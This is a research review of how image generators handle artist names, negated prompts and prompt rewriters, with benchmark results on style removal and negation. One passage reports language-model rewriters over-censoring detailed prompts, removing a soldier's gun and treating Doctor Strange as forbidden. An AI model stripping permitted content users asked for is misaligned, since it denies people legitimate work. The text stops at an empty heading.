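A high score shows that a picture resembles an artist's typical work in the features CSD has learned, but the resemblance may not be specific to that artist. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this on 1,799 real works by 91 artists. For each artist, he compared the typical similarity between two of the artist's own works with the typical similarity between the artist's works and those of each other artist. For 23 of the 91, the works were typically more similar to some other artist's than to one another. Two works by Eugène Delacroix typically scored 0.37, while a Delacroix and a Goya typically scored 0.46.

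The reversal was statistically clear only for Delacroix and the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai. For the rest of the 23, it could be due to the small number of works. Frochte had also deliberately included several artists from each tradition, which makes the test harder. But the problem also appeared in two larger collections that he hadn't selected, for 19 of 128 artists in one and 646 of 1,639 in the other. In a larger collection, each artist is more likely to have others with a similar style, so a test on a few very different painters will make the measure seem more reliable than it is. Three other image encoders had the same weakness.

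These results also cast doubt on fixed thresholds. The 0.5 threshold applies to averaged prototypes, which usually give higher scores than pairs of single works. Applying it to single works would wrongly classify most of Delacroix's paintings as lacking his style.

A test of rewriting can therefore give a false positive when artists share a movement. Suppose a rewriter replaces "Monet" with "Impressionist oil painting", and the generator draws a river scene that any of half a dozen painters could have painted. A score against Monet alone would suggest that his style survived, but the picture might score as high against Sisley.

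CSD can also miss a style that is present. Frochte fine-tuned the FLUX.1-dev generator on paintings by Isaac Levitan, a Russian landscape painter, and prompted it with descriptions of Levitan's works. CSD rated 55 of the 60 pictures as closer to the style of Ivan Shishkin, who painted similar forests, than to Levitan's. A test of a rewriter on Levitan could therefore count his style as removed when it was still in the picture.

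Part of the trouble is that some artists' works sit in a crowded region of the vector space and score fairly high against almost everything. Goya is the main example. Frochte recommends a correction from research on translating words:

corrected score = 2 × (average similarity to the artist's works) − (crowding around the picture) − (average crowding around the artist's works)

"Crowding" is the average similarity to the nearest neighbours in the whole collection. When Frochte scored each work against an artist's whole set of works, as most evaluations do, correcting for crowding cut the number of reversed artists from 15 to 4. Among pictures from a generator fine-tuned on Kyōsai, the share that matched him better than his closest rival rose from 12 to 78 percent with the correction. For Levitan, the share rose only from 8 to 10 percent.

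### Comparing with other artists

A better test compares the generated picture's resemblance to the artist with that of other real artists. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, call their standard "unprecedented similarity". It requires that

similarity(artist, generated pictures) ≥ similarity(artist, any other existing artist)

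The researchers think it may be unfair to accuse an image generator of copying Monet if Sisley's real paintings are closer to Monet's than the generated ones are. Their method flags a set of pictures if a classifier assigns at least half of them to one artist. They checked it on real works by each artist's closest rival. It wrongly flagged the rival for only three artists, and in each case the classifier assigned the generated pictures to the artist with more confidence than it did the rival's works.

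The standard handles false positives well, but it protects artists with close followers the least. A painter whose pupils imitated her faithfully would find the standard very hard to meet, even if the generator had learned the style from her work.

*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper et al., 2023) used CLIP to compare real images from 70 artists with Stable Diffusion's imitations. For 63 artists, the real images were significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of others. But when the researchers assigned the real images to artists at random, the same test still gave a significant result for about 16. This control shows that a significant result alone doesn't establish successful imitation.

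### Telling from a picture which artist the prompt named

*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how an artist's name in a prompt affects the image. The researchers assembled 1.95 million images whose prompts named one or more of 110 artists, and tested whether a program could tell from the image alone which artist the prompt had named. Most of the images came from Stable Diffusion XL, and the rest from Stable Diffusion 1.5, PixArt-Σ and Midjourney.

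The researchers paired each of 500 simple prompts and 1,000 complex ones with many artists' names. The simple prompts had the form "A picture of [something] in the style of [artist]". The complex ones came from Midjourney users, and the researchers swapped in the names of other artists. One was for a hyper-realistic 3D render, in an artist's style, of the zodiac sign Pisces as a cat.

For three of the generators, the researchers also regenerated each picture with the same prompt and random seed but without the name. The seed fixes the noise that the generator starts from, so the two runs differ only in the name. The table gives average CLIP similarities. A lower number in the first two columns means that the name changed the picture more.

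| Generator | With and without the name: simple | With and without the name: complex | Named picture and artist's real work: simple | Named picture and artist's real work: complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 0.476 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.522 | 0.441 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.527 |

The name changed the picture less on every generator when the prompt was complex. Classifiers also identified the artist less accurately. The best one picked the right artist out of 100 for 76 percent of the Stable Diffusion XL pictures made from simple prompts and 41 percent of those made from complex prompts. The best accuracy at detecting whether the prompt had named any artist fell from 92.5 to about 71 percent, where guessing would give 50.

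CSD identified the named artist for only 32 percent of the simple pictures when Su and colleagues looked for the closest match among the artists' real works, but for 66 percent when they looked among other generated pictures. Generated imitations of an artist's style evidently differ from the artist's actual work, so a test of rewriting needs pictures from prompts that name the artist as a baseline.

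### Does detail carry the style or drown it out?

The name may matter less in a complex prompt because the other details already convey the artist's style, so the name adds little, or because those details compete with the style and weaken it. If the details convey the style, deleting the name from a long prompt will leave much of that style in the image, and a rewriter that adds detail may reintroduce it.

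The results suggest that the details drown out the artist's style, at least for these prompts. If the details had carried the style, the pictures made with the artist's name should have stayed close to the artist's real work, but they moved further away. CLIP somewhat exaggerates the effect, because two pictures of a cat-shaped zodiac sign share a lot of content whatever their style, and few artists painted anything like it. But shared content alone can't explain the drop in the classifier's accuracy, because each prompt appeared with every artist's name.

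However, the design made it unlikely that the rest of the prompt would carry the artist's style. A user who wrote a prompt for Alphonse Mucha would have chosen details that suited Mucha, and those details don't suit Fra Angelico when his name is swapped in. A rewriter describes the style of the artist it has to hide, so its details are much more likely to carry that style.

The Midjourney pictures are the exception, because they came from users' original prompts with the original names. They were closer to the artists' real work (0.541) than the complex pictures from any other generator in the study. This could be because well-matched details carry some of the style, or because Midjourney is better at imitating artists.

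Somepalli and colleagues contradict themselves on how prompt length affects the copying of style. In their analysis, they report that noticeable copying usually occurred only when prompts were shorter and mentioned things typical of the artist, but they conclude that longer, more complex prompts led to more copying. The analysis fits the measurements by Su and colleagues better. Typical subjects also matter for rewriting, because a request for water lilies and a footbridge can suggest Monet without naming him or describing his brushwork.

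### Generators that barely respond to the name

Su and colleagues left two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, out of their main test because adding an artist's name to the prompt often changed the image little or not at all. Even with simple prompts, the models produced nearly the same photographic pictures with or without a name. The researchers suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that the models might still reproduce a style if the prompt describes it.

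Frochte found much the same for FLUX.1-dev. He generated 66 pictures for each of a group of artists, with prompts that ended in "art by" and the artist's name, and checked which of 91 artists each picture matched best. The Japanese printmaker Sharaku was the best match for 56 percent of the pictures generated with his name. The American landscape painter Frederic Edwin Church was the best match for only 26 percent of his but among the five closest for 88 percent, so his name often produced the style of his school rather than his own. Van Gogh was the best match for 2 percent and Monet for none. Monet's result may be partly due to the measure, because after Frochte fine-tuned the model on Monet's paintings, only 15 percent of its pictures matched Monet best, even though they visibly had his style.

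If a model responds weakly to an artist's name, deleting the name changes the picture little. Replacing it with a description could even bring the picture closer to the artist's style. This doesn't apply to all new generators, since GPT-Image-2 responds strongly to Van Gogh's name. A model that responds weakly to artists' names may also respond more strongly to characters' names. In Sony AI's tests, FLUX.1-dev drew something recognisable for nearly half of the named characters, celebrities and logos.

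### The test that is missing

A non-exhaustive search of research papers found no direct test of whether rewriting a prompt removes an artist's style. In such a test, a language model would replace the artist's name with a description meant to avoid imitation, and researchers would score the resulting images against the artist's work.

The test by Wei and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether a style survives removal of the artist's name. In it, ChatGPT's descriptions reproduced styles much less often than the artists' names did. But ChatGPT was trying to evoke the styles, and the test could not distinguish an artist's style from a movement's.

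A proper test would need at least four kinds of prompt, all run with the same seeds. The examples below are for Monet and include a rewrite of the kind ChatGPT's three-adjective rule required.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | a sleeping dog | Resemblance to Monet with no style requested |
| Movement and medium only | an Impressionist oil painting of a sleeping dog | Resemblance due to the movement |
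| Rewritten | an Impressionist oil painting of a sleeping dog, hazy, luminous and dappled | Resemblance after rewriting |
| Named | a sleeping dog in the style of Claude Monet | Resemblance with the name |

The prompt uses a dog because dogs are an unusual subject for many painters. Somepalli and colleagues used dogs in one of their own tests for the same reason. A lily pond would evoke Monet's style even if the prompt didn't name him.

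The share of Monet's individual style that survives rewriting would then be roughly:

(rewritten − movement and medium only) / (named − movement and medium only)

Suppose "a sleeping dog" scores 0.30, the movement prompt 0.55, the rewritten prompt 0.65 and the prompt with the artist's name 0.80 (invented numbers). The name adds 0.25 to the movement prompt's score and the rewritten prompt adds 0.10, so 40 percent of the name's effect survives. An experimenter who skipped the movement prompt and measured from "a sleeping dog" would get 0.35 out of 0.50, or 70 percent. The extra 30 percentage points would come from Impressionism in general. If the name adds almost nothing, as on FLUX.1-dev, the fraction is meaningless and the experimenter has to compare the scores directly.

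With a famous artist, the movement prompt may itself produce the artist's style. If a generator associates "Impressionist" with Monet by default, subtracting the movement prompt's score hides how much of his style survives. To detect this, the experimenter should also score the movement prompt's pictures against Sisley, Camille Pissarro and other Impressionists, correcting for crowding. If Monet scores well above the others, the movement's name is acting as an indirect anchor for him.

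The generator may have seen so little of an obscure artist's work that even a prompt with the name fails to reproduce the style, so a low score after rewriting doesn't measure the rewriter's effect. A faithful description of an obscure painter's style may also produce that of a more famous painter who worked in a similar way. The test should therefore report results separately for famous and obscure artists, and include many of each, because some styles are much easier to remove than others. When Kim and colleagues used artists' names as negative prompts, a classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 15 percent of the pictures, but that of Leonid Afremov, a painter of brightly coloured city scenes, in 93 percent.

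Finally, people with art training should rank the pictures without knowing which prompt produced them. Mixing in real paintings by the artist's contemporaries would show whether the judges can tell Monet from Sisley.

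## Tests of prompts that say what to leave out

A rewriter can keep the target concept in the prompt and forbid it instead of deleting it, for example by asking for a plumber "with no red cap". It can also pass on a user's own negation, such as "not in the style of Picasso". Whether this helps depends on how well generators follow negated prompts, which researchers have tested mostly with everyday objects.

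### The pink elephant

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, looked for a similar effect in image generators. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw an abstract idea without some concrete thing, such as loneliness without a turtle, and checked the pictures by eye. The unwanted thing was missing from only 24 percent of the pictures. That share rose to 35 percent when the prompt also defined the abstract word, and to 48 percent when it named a substitute ("include" one thing "instead of" another). The substitute gave the generator something definite to draw, but the prompt still contained the unwanted word.

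Having a language model rewrite the prompt didn't necessarily help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to draw love without a white bear, GPT-4 wrote DALL·E 3 a long prompt that still mentioned white bears in order to exclude them. It also suggested "a caring gesture between animals of different species". The resulting picture contained a white bear, though this is only one example.

Hwang and colleagues didn't test the prompt "loneliness" on its own to see how often a turtle appeared. Turtles would presumably have been rare, so the word "turtle" probably caused them to appear, but the study doesn't show how large the effect was.

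### T2I-NSI

The largest test of negated prompts is T2I-NSI, a benchmark that Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) introduced in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. A language model wrote its 759,869 pairs of prompts from a catalogue of 5,082 objects. In each pair, one prompt requests a concept and the other negates it. The researchers generated images for about 152,000 pairs on three open models and for smaller sets on three commercial ones. Both prompts in a pair used the same random seed where the generator allowed it.

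Three programs then scored each picture from 0 to 1 for the presence of the concept: CLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and an object detector. The middle score of the three counts as the concept's presence. The programs always looked for the positive phrase, such as "an ambulance", so the result didn't depend on whether they understood "not". The benchmark's main score is:

negation sensitivity = presence when requested − presence when negated

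A perfect generator would score 1, and one that drew the same thing either way would score 0. One pair of prompts is "An ambulance is on the road on a rural highway with green fields" and a version that begins "There is not an ambulance on the road". Suppose the first picture gets 0.95 from the question-answering model, 0.80 from the detector and 0.60 from CLIP, and the second gets 0.90, 0.78 and 0.60 (invented numbers). The middle scores are 0.80 and 0.78, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.02. The benchmark counts a concept as present at 0.7 or above and as absent at 0.3 or below, so the ambulance is present under both prompts. In the actual test, all three open models failed this pair by drawing the ambulance both times. On another pair, which said that a tiger was "absent" from a jungle clearing, two of the three left the tiger out.

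| Generator | Sensitivity | Present under both prompts | Partly suppressed | Removed when negated | Too weak to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 (small version) | 0.038 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 0.03% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 7.7% | 19.0% | 2.0% | 71.4% |
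| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 0% | 67.5% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image is the model Google calls Nano Banana. Midjourney's figures come from only 228 pairs. The commercial models were tested on different prompts from the open ones, but when Gautam and colleagues ran the open models on GPT-Image-1.5's prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about three and a half times the open models' average.

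In only 5 of about 456,000 cases on the open models, the concept appeared when the prompt negated it but not when the prompt asked for it. Generators therefore don't treat "no ambulance" as a stronger request for an ambulance than "an ambulance", and mostly draw much the same picture for both.

FLUX.2 scored higher when the negated prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean" (0.058), than when it used "no" or "not" (0.027). This fits the developers' advice to say what should be in the picture, because an opposite does that. All three open models scored lowest on negated relations, such as "not on the table".

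### Why the scores are so low

A sensitivity of 0.09 doesn't mean the generator obeyed 9 percent of the negations. For well over half the pairs, the concept scored below 0.7 even in the picture that was supposed to show it. Gautam and colleagues call these cases weakly rendered, and the benchmark can't classify them as successes or failures. Their sensitivity is close to zero, so they also lower the average.

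Many of these concepts were probably easy to see. CLIP's scores mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.63, so a concept could reach 0.7 only if both other programs gave it a high score. The question-answering model's score was on average 0.09 to 0.16 lower for the negated picture than for the requested one, while CLIP's and the detector's hardly changed. Suppose the generator left out the ambulance, as the prompt required, but only the question-answering model's score reflected this, falling from 0.95 to 0.05, while the detector still gave 0.78 and CLIP 0.59. The middle score would then fall from 0.80 to 0.59, a sensitivity of only 0.21.

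Nine people rated a sample of the pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. They found the concept present under both prompts in 60 percent of cases, far more than the 13 to 16 percent in the automatic results. They also found more successes, 6.2 percent compared with 0.5 percent for the automatic labels on the same sample. The automatic labels understate both outcomes because they leave so many pairs unclassified. The raters often disagreed with each other, but their ratings still show fairly clearly that these two generators usually drew the concept that the prompt was meant to exclude.

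### The missing baseline

These results don't show that the words "no ambulance" bring an ambulance into the picture. The generator might have drawn one on that road anyway. To find out, an experimenter needs a third prompt that never mentions the concept, and a second subtraction:

effect of naming = presence with "no X" − presence when the prompt never mentions X

Suppose a lamp appears in 90 percent of pictures for "a desk with a lamp" and in 60 percent for "a desk without a lamp" (invented numbers). The difference, 0.30, is the sensitivity. It doesn't show whether a rewriter should write "without a lamp" or not mention a lamp at all, because that depends on how often plain "a desk" produces one. If the rate for plain "a desk" is 40 percent, adding "without a lamp" makes lamps more common, so the rewriter should leave the lamp unmentioned. If the rate is 75 percent, the phrase makes lamps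 less common, so the rewriter should include it.

Neither T2I-NSI nor *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) includes this third prompt. *NegT2IBench* has 4,800 prompts, from which eleven generator configurations produced 211,200 images. The prompts negate colours, materials and relations between objects but require the objects to appear, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. Of the statements that failed, 41.5 percent failed because the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

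The effect was strongest for colour. Pictures passed 85.0 percent of the time when the prompt requested a colour and 31.3 percent when it excluded one. Elfatairy and colleagues say the proper control would be a prompt that mentions no colour, which they leave for future work. Even without that control, naming the colour probably caused many of the failures. Missing or surplus objects spoiled at most 15 percent of the pictures when a colour was requested. If they were no more common when a colour was excluded, over half of the pictures in that group failed because of the forbidden colour. The benchmark uses ten colours, and a prompt for a plain "cup" seems unlikely to produce the forbidden one that often. However, the judging program also fails a picture when the forbidden colour nearly ties with another.

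Colour is also more like an artist's style than a lamp or an ambulance is, because every cup has some colour, just as every picture has some style.

For proximity between objects, the pass rate fell only slightly, from 45.8 to 43.2 percent. The benchmark counts any two objects as either near each other or far apart, so a generator can satisfy "not near" by luck, and the small drop doesn't show that generators can follow the negation.

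### A study with a baseline

In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did measure how often the unwanted thing appears when the prompt doesn't name it. They study "over-realization", their term for a generator drawing something that the prompt mentions but doesn't call for. Their benchmark includes 200 negated prompts, such as one for a bathroom with sinks and mirrors and "no horse anywhere in the scene". For the baseline, they replaced the unwanted word with a blank and generated the picture again. They also ran the five open generators on prompts expanded by two commercial-style rewriters, Alibaba's for Qwen-Image and Ideogram's Magic Prompt. The table shows how often the unwanted thing appeared.

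| Generator | Word blanked out | Original negated prompt | After the Qwen rewriter | After the Ideogram rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% | not tested | not tested |
| Ideogram v3 | 2% | 8% | not tested | not tested |
| Nano Banana | 3% | 12% | not tested | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0% | 34% | 27% | 7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2% | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| OmniGen2 | 1% | 51% | 20% | 9% |
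| Qwen-Image | 1% | 64% | 81% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1% | 64% | 34% | 11% |

On the open models, the first two columns are strong evidence that writing "no X" in a prompt makes X appear. An unlikely object, such as a horse in a bathroom, almost never appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, but the unwanted object appeared in a third to two thirds of the pictures when the prompt said to leave it out. Each rate could be off by up to 13 percentage points, but the differences are much larger. The language model Claude Opus 5 labeled the pictures, and its labels matched human labels perfectly on the negated prompts in a held-out test.

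The commercial generators did far better, and naming had no effect on GPT-Image-1.5. This doesn't necessarily mean that its image model can process "no". According to Huang and colleagues, commercial systems rewrite prompts internally, so GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter may have deleted the horse before the prompt reached the image model.

GPT-Image-1.5 also looks much better here than in T2I-NSI, where the negated concept was at least partly present in 36 percent of pairs. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. T2I-NSI includes attributes, relations and things that belong in the scene, whereas these templates often forbid an object that nobody would expect. Huang and colleagues also collected 62 negated prompts written by real users. Most ruled out a feature of the subject, as in "faceless" or "without laces". GPT-Image-1.5 drew the unwanted feature 28 percent of the time, Nano Banana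 38 percent, and the open models 67 to 72 percent. The researchers didn't measure how often these features appear when the prompt doesn't mention them. That baseline would have been high, because faces, for example, usually have noses. The generator's tendency to draw a subject's usual features may therefore cause more of these failures than the presence of the word in the prompt.

At the opposite extreme, some things often appear without anyone mentioning them. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Ko, Park and colleagues collected 200 such cases, including the bathtub that generators tend to add to a bathroom. They cite earlier reports that writing "no" or "without" can make the unwanted thing appear more often than not mentioning it. Guo and Du noted the same effect for scientists without glasses.

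Together, the results from T2I-NSI and from Huang and colleagues show that open models usually produce more X when the prompt says "no X" than when it never mentions X, at least when X is unlikely in the scene, and slightly less than when the prompt asks for X. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order for text models. A concept was easiest to recover from a model's internal activity after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and much harder when the text had never mentioned it.

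None of these studies compared "a cat, not in the style of Picasso" with "a cat". The results for objects and colours suggest that an open model would produce a more Picasso-like image from the first prompt, provided it responds to his name at all. Su and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev often barely responds to it.

### What rewriters do with a negation

The last two columns of the table matter most for prompt rewriting. Both rewriters received the same negated prompts. Ideogram's rewriter dropped the unwanted word from 95 percent of them. The Qwen rewriter kept it in all of them and restated the exclusion in 98 percent, with sentences such as "No toilet is visible in the frame". Leaving aside eight prompts whose unwanted object is a normal part of the scene, Huang and colleagues found the object in 0 percent of the pictures when the rewriter had dropped the word and in 35 percent when it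 had restated the exclusion. On the Qwen-Image generator, the Qwen rewriter raised the rate from 64 to 81 percent.

This is close to a direct comparison of implicit and explicit avoidance, and implicit avoidance worked much better. But the two rewriters also differed in other ways, so how they treated the word may not explain the whole difference. The objects were also easy cases. Dropping "horse" from a bathroom prompt leaves nothing that suggests a horse, whereas a description of Mario without his name can still include his cap and moustache.

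The same difference showed up when the prompt mentioned something only as a comparison. For "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Nano Banana put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Across such prompts, the thing used for comparison wrongly appeared in 33 percent of pictures when the rewriter kept the mention and in 4 percent when the rewriter removed it. A rewriter that describes a plumber as "unlike Mario" or a painting as "less angular than a Picasso" would presumably run the same risk.

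An explicit prohibition can still work on some systems. Huang and colleagues took 118 prompts containing comparisons and added a sentence saying that the thing used for comparison should not appear. The share of pictures showing it fell from 57 to 8 percent with GPT-Image-1.5 but rose from 54 to 66 percent with the open models. The best wording therefore depends on the generator, and a company that changes its image model would have to test its rewriter again.

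A test of these prompts would also need a suitable measure. Many researchers use CLIPScore to check whether a picture matches its prompt, but it tends to give higher scores to pictures that include what the prompt says to leave out. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made by the same generator from the same negated prompt, one with the forbidden thing and one without. CLIPScore gave the wrong picture the higher score in 75 percent of the pairs. VQAScore, which uses a model's answer to whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, gave the right one the higher score in 95 percent. If a developer tuned a rewriter for CLIPScore, the rewriter might keep the words it should remove.

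### Editing the numbers that encode the prompt

If the rewriter can't remove the unwanted word without losing part of the request, a developer can change how the generator processes that word. The simplest attempt in *NegT2IBench* replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one specially trained on negation, which raised overall accuracy only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The two runs also used different guidance scales, so even this small gain may not come from the encoder.

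Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, edit the encoder's output instead. For "a shoe without laces", a language model writes one set of prompts about the unwanted thing, such as a sneaker with tied shoelaces, and another about an acceptable result, such as a slip-on shoe with a seamless upper. The text encoder turns each set into vectors, and a standard matrix calculation finds the main direction that each set has in common. The method then replaces the original prompt's vector *x* with:

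new vector = (*I* − *B*)*S* *x* + *S*(*I* − *B*) *x*

*S* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the wanted direction. *B* does the same for the unwanted direction, and *I* leaves a vector unchanged, so *I* − *B* removes the part that points towards laces. The two terms apply the same steps in opposite orders. The first tends to damage the look of the scene, and the researchers use the second to restore it.

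On 480 negated prompts, the method raised the average TIFA score from 0.460 to 0.595 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.661 to 0.842 on FLUX.1. TIFA measures how many of a question-answering model's answers about the picture fit the prompt. Another method, which works on the generator's attention, averaged 0.826 on FLUX.1, so the advantage over existing methods was small there. For prompts with the word "without", the score on FLUX.1 rose from 0.250 to 0.667.

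Park and colleagues also tried to remove artists' styles, which none of the other studies did. They measured the CLIP similarity between the pictures and two versions of the text, one with the artist's name and one without. On FLUX.1, similarity to the version with the name fell from 0.473 to 0.411 for Picasso and from 0.732 to 0.581 for Van Gogh. On Stable Diffusion XL, similarity to the version with Van Gogh's name rose from 0.607 to 0.721, when it should have fallen. Several rows of the results give identical figures for the two versions of the text, which would be a strange coincidence, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. As in other tests of style, CLIP similarity also can't separate Picasso from Cubism.

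The results were more encouraging when people judged the pictures. Asked which picture best followed a request to remove a concept, 32 people gave the new method 61 percent of their votes, concept erasure 27 percent, and the unmodified model 13 percent.

### Steering the generator's activity

Researchers at Apple go further into the generator. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, first ran 2,048 captions with and without an added phrase about a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. For each activation (one number inside the network), they fitted a simple formula that turns its typical values with the elephant into its typical values without it. During generation, the system applies that formula at an adjustable strength:

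new activation = (1 − *λ*) × *a* + *λ* × (*ω* × *a* + *β*)

Here *a* is the original activation, and *ω* and *β* are the two fitted numbers. *λ* sets how much of the correction applies, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. If an activation is 3 and the fitted formula gives 1, *λ* = 0.5 produces 2.

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion XL and a fast version of FLUX, using 512 new captions with phrases such as "without a pink elephant". One prompt described a plate of rice, beans, broccoli and meat, with a pink elephant missing. The unmodified model drew a prominent elephant, which gradually disappeared as *λ* rose. Across the test, the method removed the unwanted animals while keeping more of the original scene than a rival steering method, which needed such a strong correction that it destroyed the rest of the picture. Ordinary negative prompts left unwanted things in the image in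 some of the researchers' examples.

The method needs access to the network's internals and a separate set of fitted numbers for each concept. A company could prepare these numbers for a list of famous characters, but not for every artist a user might name.

When a concept appears in an image although the prompt never mentions it, something like a negative prompt may be necessary, because the rewriter has no word to delete. Ko and colleagues tested a method for such cases, including unrequested bathtubs in pictures of bathrooms. Their system puts the unwanted concept in a separate negative prompt and compares the effects of the two prompts inside the generator's attention layers. It subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's effect that the ordinary prompt doesn't share, which protects the rest of the bathroom. The method beat the second-best one by 18.8 percent in human preference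 scores. The researchers also tried generating the picture first and then removing the unwanted thing with an image editor, but this often failed when much of the scene had to be rebuilt, as with a window. They tested ordinary objects and attributes, not characters such as Mario, who can appear in response to "videogame, plumber".

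## Why the concept comes back

Mario can turn up in a picture of a plumber for several reasons. The rewriter may have described his cap. The generator may draw Mario for almost any video-game plumber. Guidance may have strengthened a faint hint of him. If the prompt included "not Mario", the text encoder may have kept the name but lost most of the negation. Each explanation has its own evidence, which is much stronger for some than for others.

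### Why rewriters keep identifying features

A commercial rewriter has to obey the service's policy and stay close to the user's request, and these goals can conflict. When He and colleagues gave both goals to their imitation of DALL·E's rewriter, it kept Mario's cap and moustache in the prompt. OpenAI's rule for artists made the conflict explicit by telling ChatGPT to drop the artist's name but keep key aspects of the style.

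For characters, though, the conflict is milder than it looks. When He and colleagues added a negative prompt, most of the remaining characters disappeared and the consistency score didn't fall, so the images could lose most of what identified the characters and still show the general subject. A user who would accept any plumber didn't need the red cap, which GPT-4 probably kept because a one-word request gave it little else to describe.

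Rewriters can also remove too much. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025), four language models rewrote prompts to make pictures of people more varied. When the prompts were already detailed, the models objected to things the user had asked for. They took away a soldier's gun, and they treated the Marvel hero Doctor Strange as a copyrighted figure to avoid. How much a rewriter keeps evidently depends on its instructions and on the request. None of these studies ran the same requests through one rewriter with and without the instruction to honour the user's intent, a comparison needed to find out how many retained cues come from that instruction.

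The conflict is harder to avoid with an artist's style. A user who asks for a cat in the style of Picasso wants that style, so a rewriter can't remove it and still fulfill the request.

### Generic words and famous examples

An image generator learns what to draw for a word from captioned pictures. If Mario is in most of the pictures whose captions mention both video games and plumbers, then drawing him is a statistically reasonable response to those words. The keyword tests by He and colleagues fit this explanation, because keywords that often share a caption with a character's name worked better than keywords chosen from plain text.

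Their counts don't measure the default association directly, however. They show how often a keyword appears with the character's name, but the association depends on what share of the keyword's pictures show the character. "Red" may appear with Mario's name in thousands of captions, but it appears in far more that have nothing to do with him. "Videogame, plumber" probably works so well because almost no other videogame characters are plumbers, apart from his brother Luigi.

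Pictures of people give clearer evidence that generators fill gaps with a default. Peinl used a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make four pictures for each of fourteen job titles with a strong male or female stereotype. The prompts didn't mention gender, but eight of the titles produced no women and four produced no men. Generators can also exaggerate an imbalance in their training data. Peinl cites an experiment by Perera and Patel in which the training faces were 57.5 percent white and 42.5 percent black, but the generated faces were 65.7 percent white. The share of male faces rose from 51.4 percent in the training set to 54.2 percent in the generated images.

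Part of the default may already be present in the text encoder's output. The word "dentist" tends to produce pictures of men. Park and colleagues took the numbers that encode it, removed the part that pointed in the same direction as "man", and added the numbers for "woman". The resulting pictures showed female dentists. They present this as an illustration and give no counts.

They also report that a prompt for "a bakery with no bread" still produces bread, while a prompt for a room with no bread does not. They attribute this to the strong link between "bakery" and "bread". That link probably makes the problem worse, but it can't be the only cause, because Huang and colleagues found that open models often drew objects the prompt had excluded even when those objects were unlikely, such as a horse in a bathroom.

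All of this evidence is indirect. To prove that captions make the generator default to Mario, researchers would have to train it twice, once with pictures of him and once without, and compare what each version draws for "videogame, plumber".

### How guidance can magnify a weak hint

In an idealised version of classifier-free guidance, the chance of getting a particular image is proportional to

p(image) × p(words | image)^*w*

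Here p(image) is how common the image would be without a prompt, and p(words | image) is how well the words fit the image, or how likely its caption is to contain them. The guidance scale is *w*. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) gives this as the distribution that guidance is meant to produce.

The formula follows from the two slots described earlier. The prediction for the prompt corresponds to p(image) × p(words | image), with weight *w*. The blank prediction corresponds to p(image) alone, with weight 1 − *w*. The weights act as powers, so the two p(image) factors combine as p(image)^*w* × p(image)^(1 − *w*) = p(image).

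As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent of the relevant images show a famous character, and that the rewritten words fit those images only twice as well as they fit the rest. The odds of getting the character start at 1 to 99, and the words multiply those odds by 2^*w*. At *w* = 1 the odds are 2 to 99, or about 2 percent. At *w* = 7.5 the multiplier is about 181, so the same words raise the odds to 181 to 99, or about 65 percent.

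The next table repeats the calculation for other degrees of fit.

| How well the words fit the character's images, compared with the rest | Share at *w* = 1 | Share at *w* = 3 | Share at *w* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as well | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Equally well | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 times as well | 1.5% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Twice as well | 2.0% | 7.5% | 65% |
| Three times as well | 2.9% | 21% | 97% |

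At a high guidance scale, removing one of several cues may achieve very little. Reducing the evidence for the character from a factor of three to a factor of two still leaves him in 65 percent of the pictures. But guidance magnifies evidence against the character just as strongly, so adding a detail that fits him badly, such as a different hair colour, can reduce his share to far below the initial 1 percent. This may partly explain why prompts for "a different character" did better than plain descriptions of the original one.

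### Where the formula goes wrong

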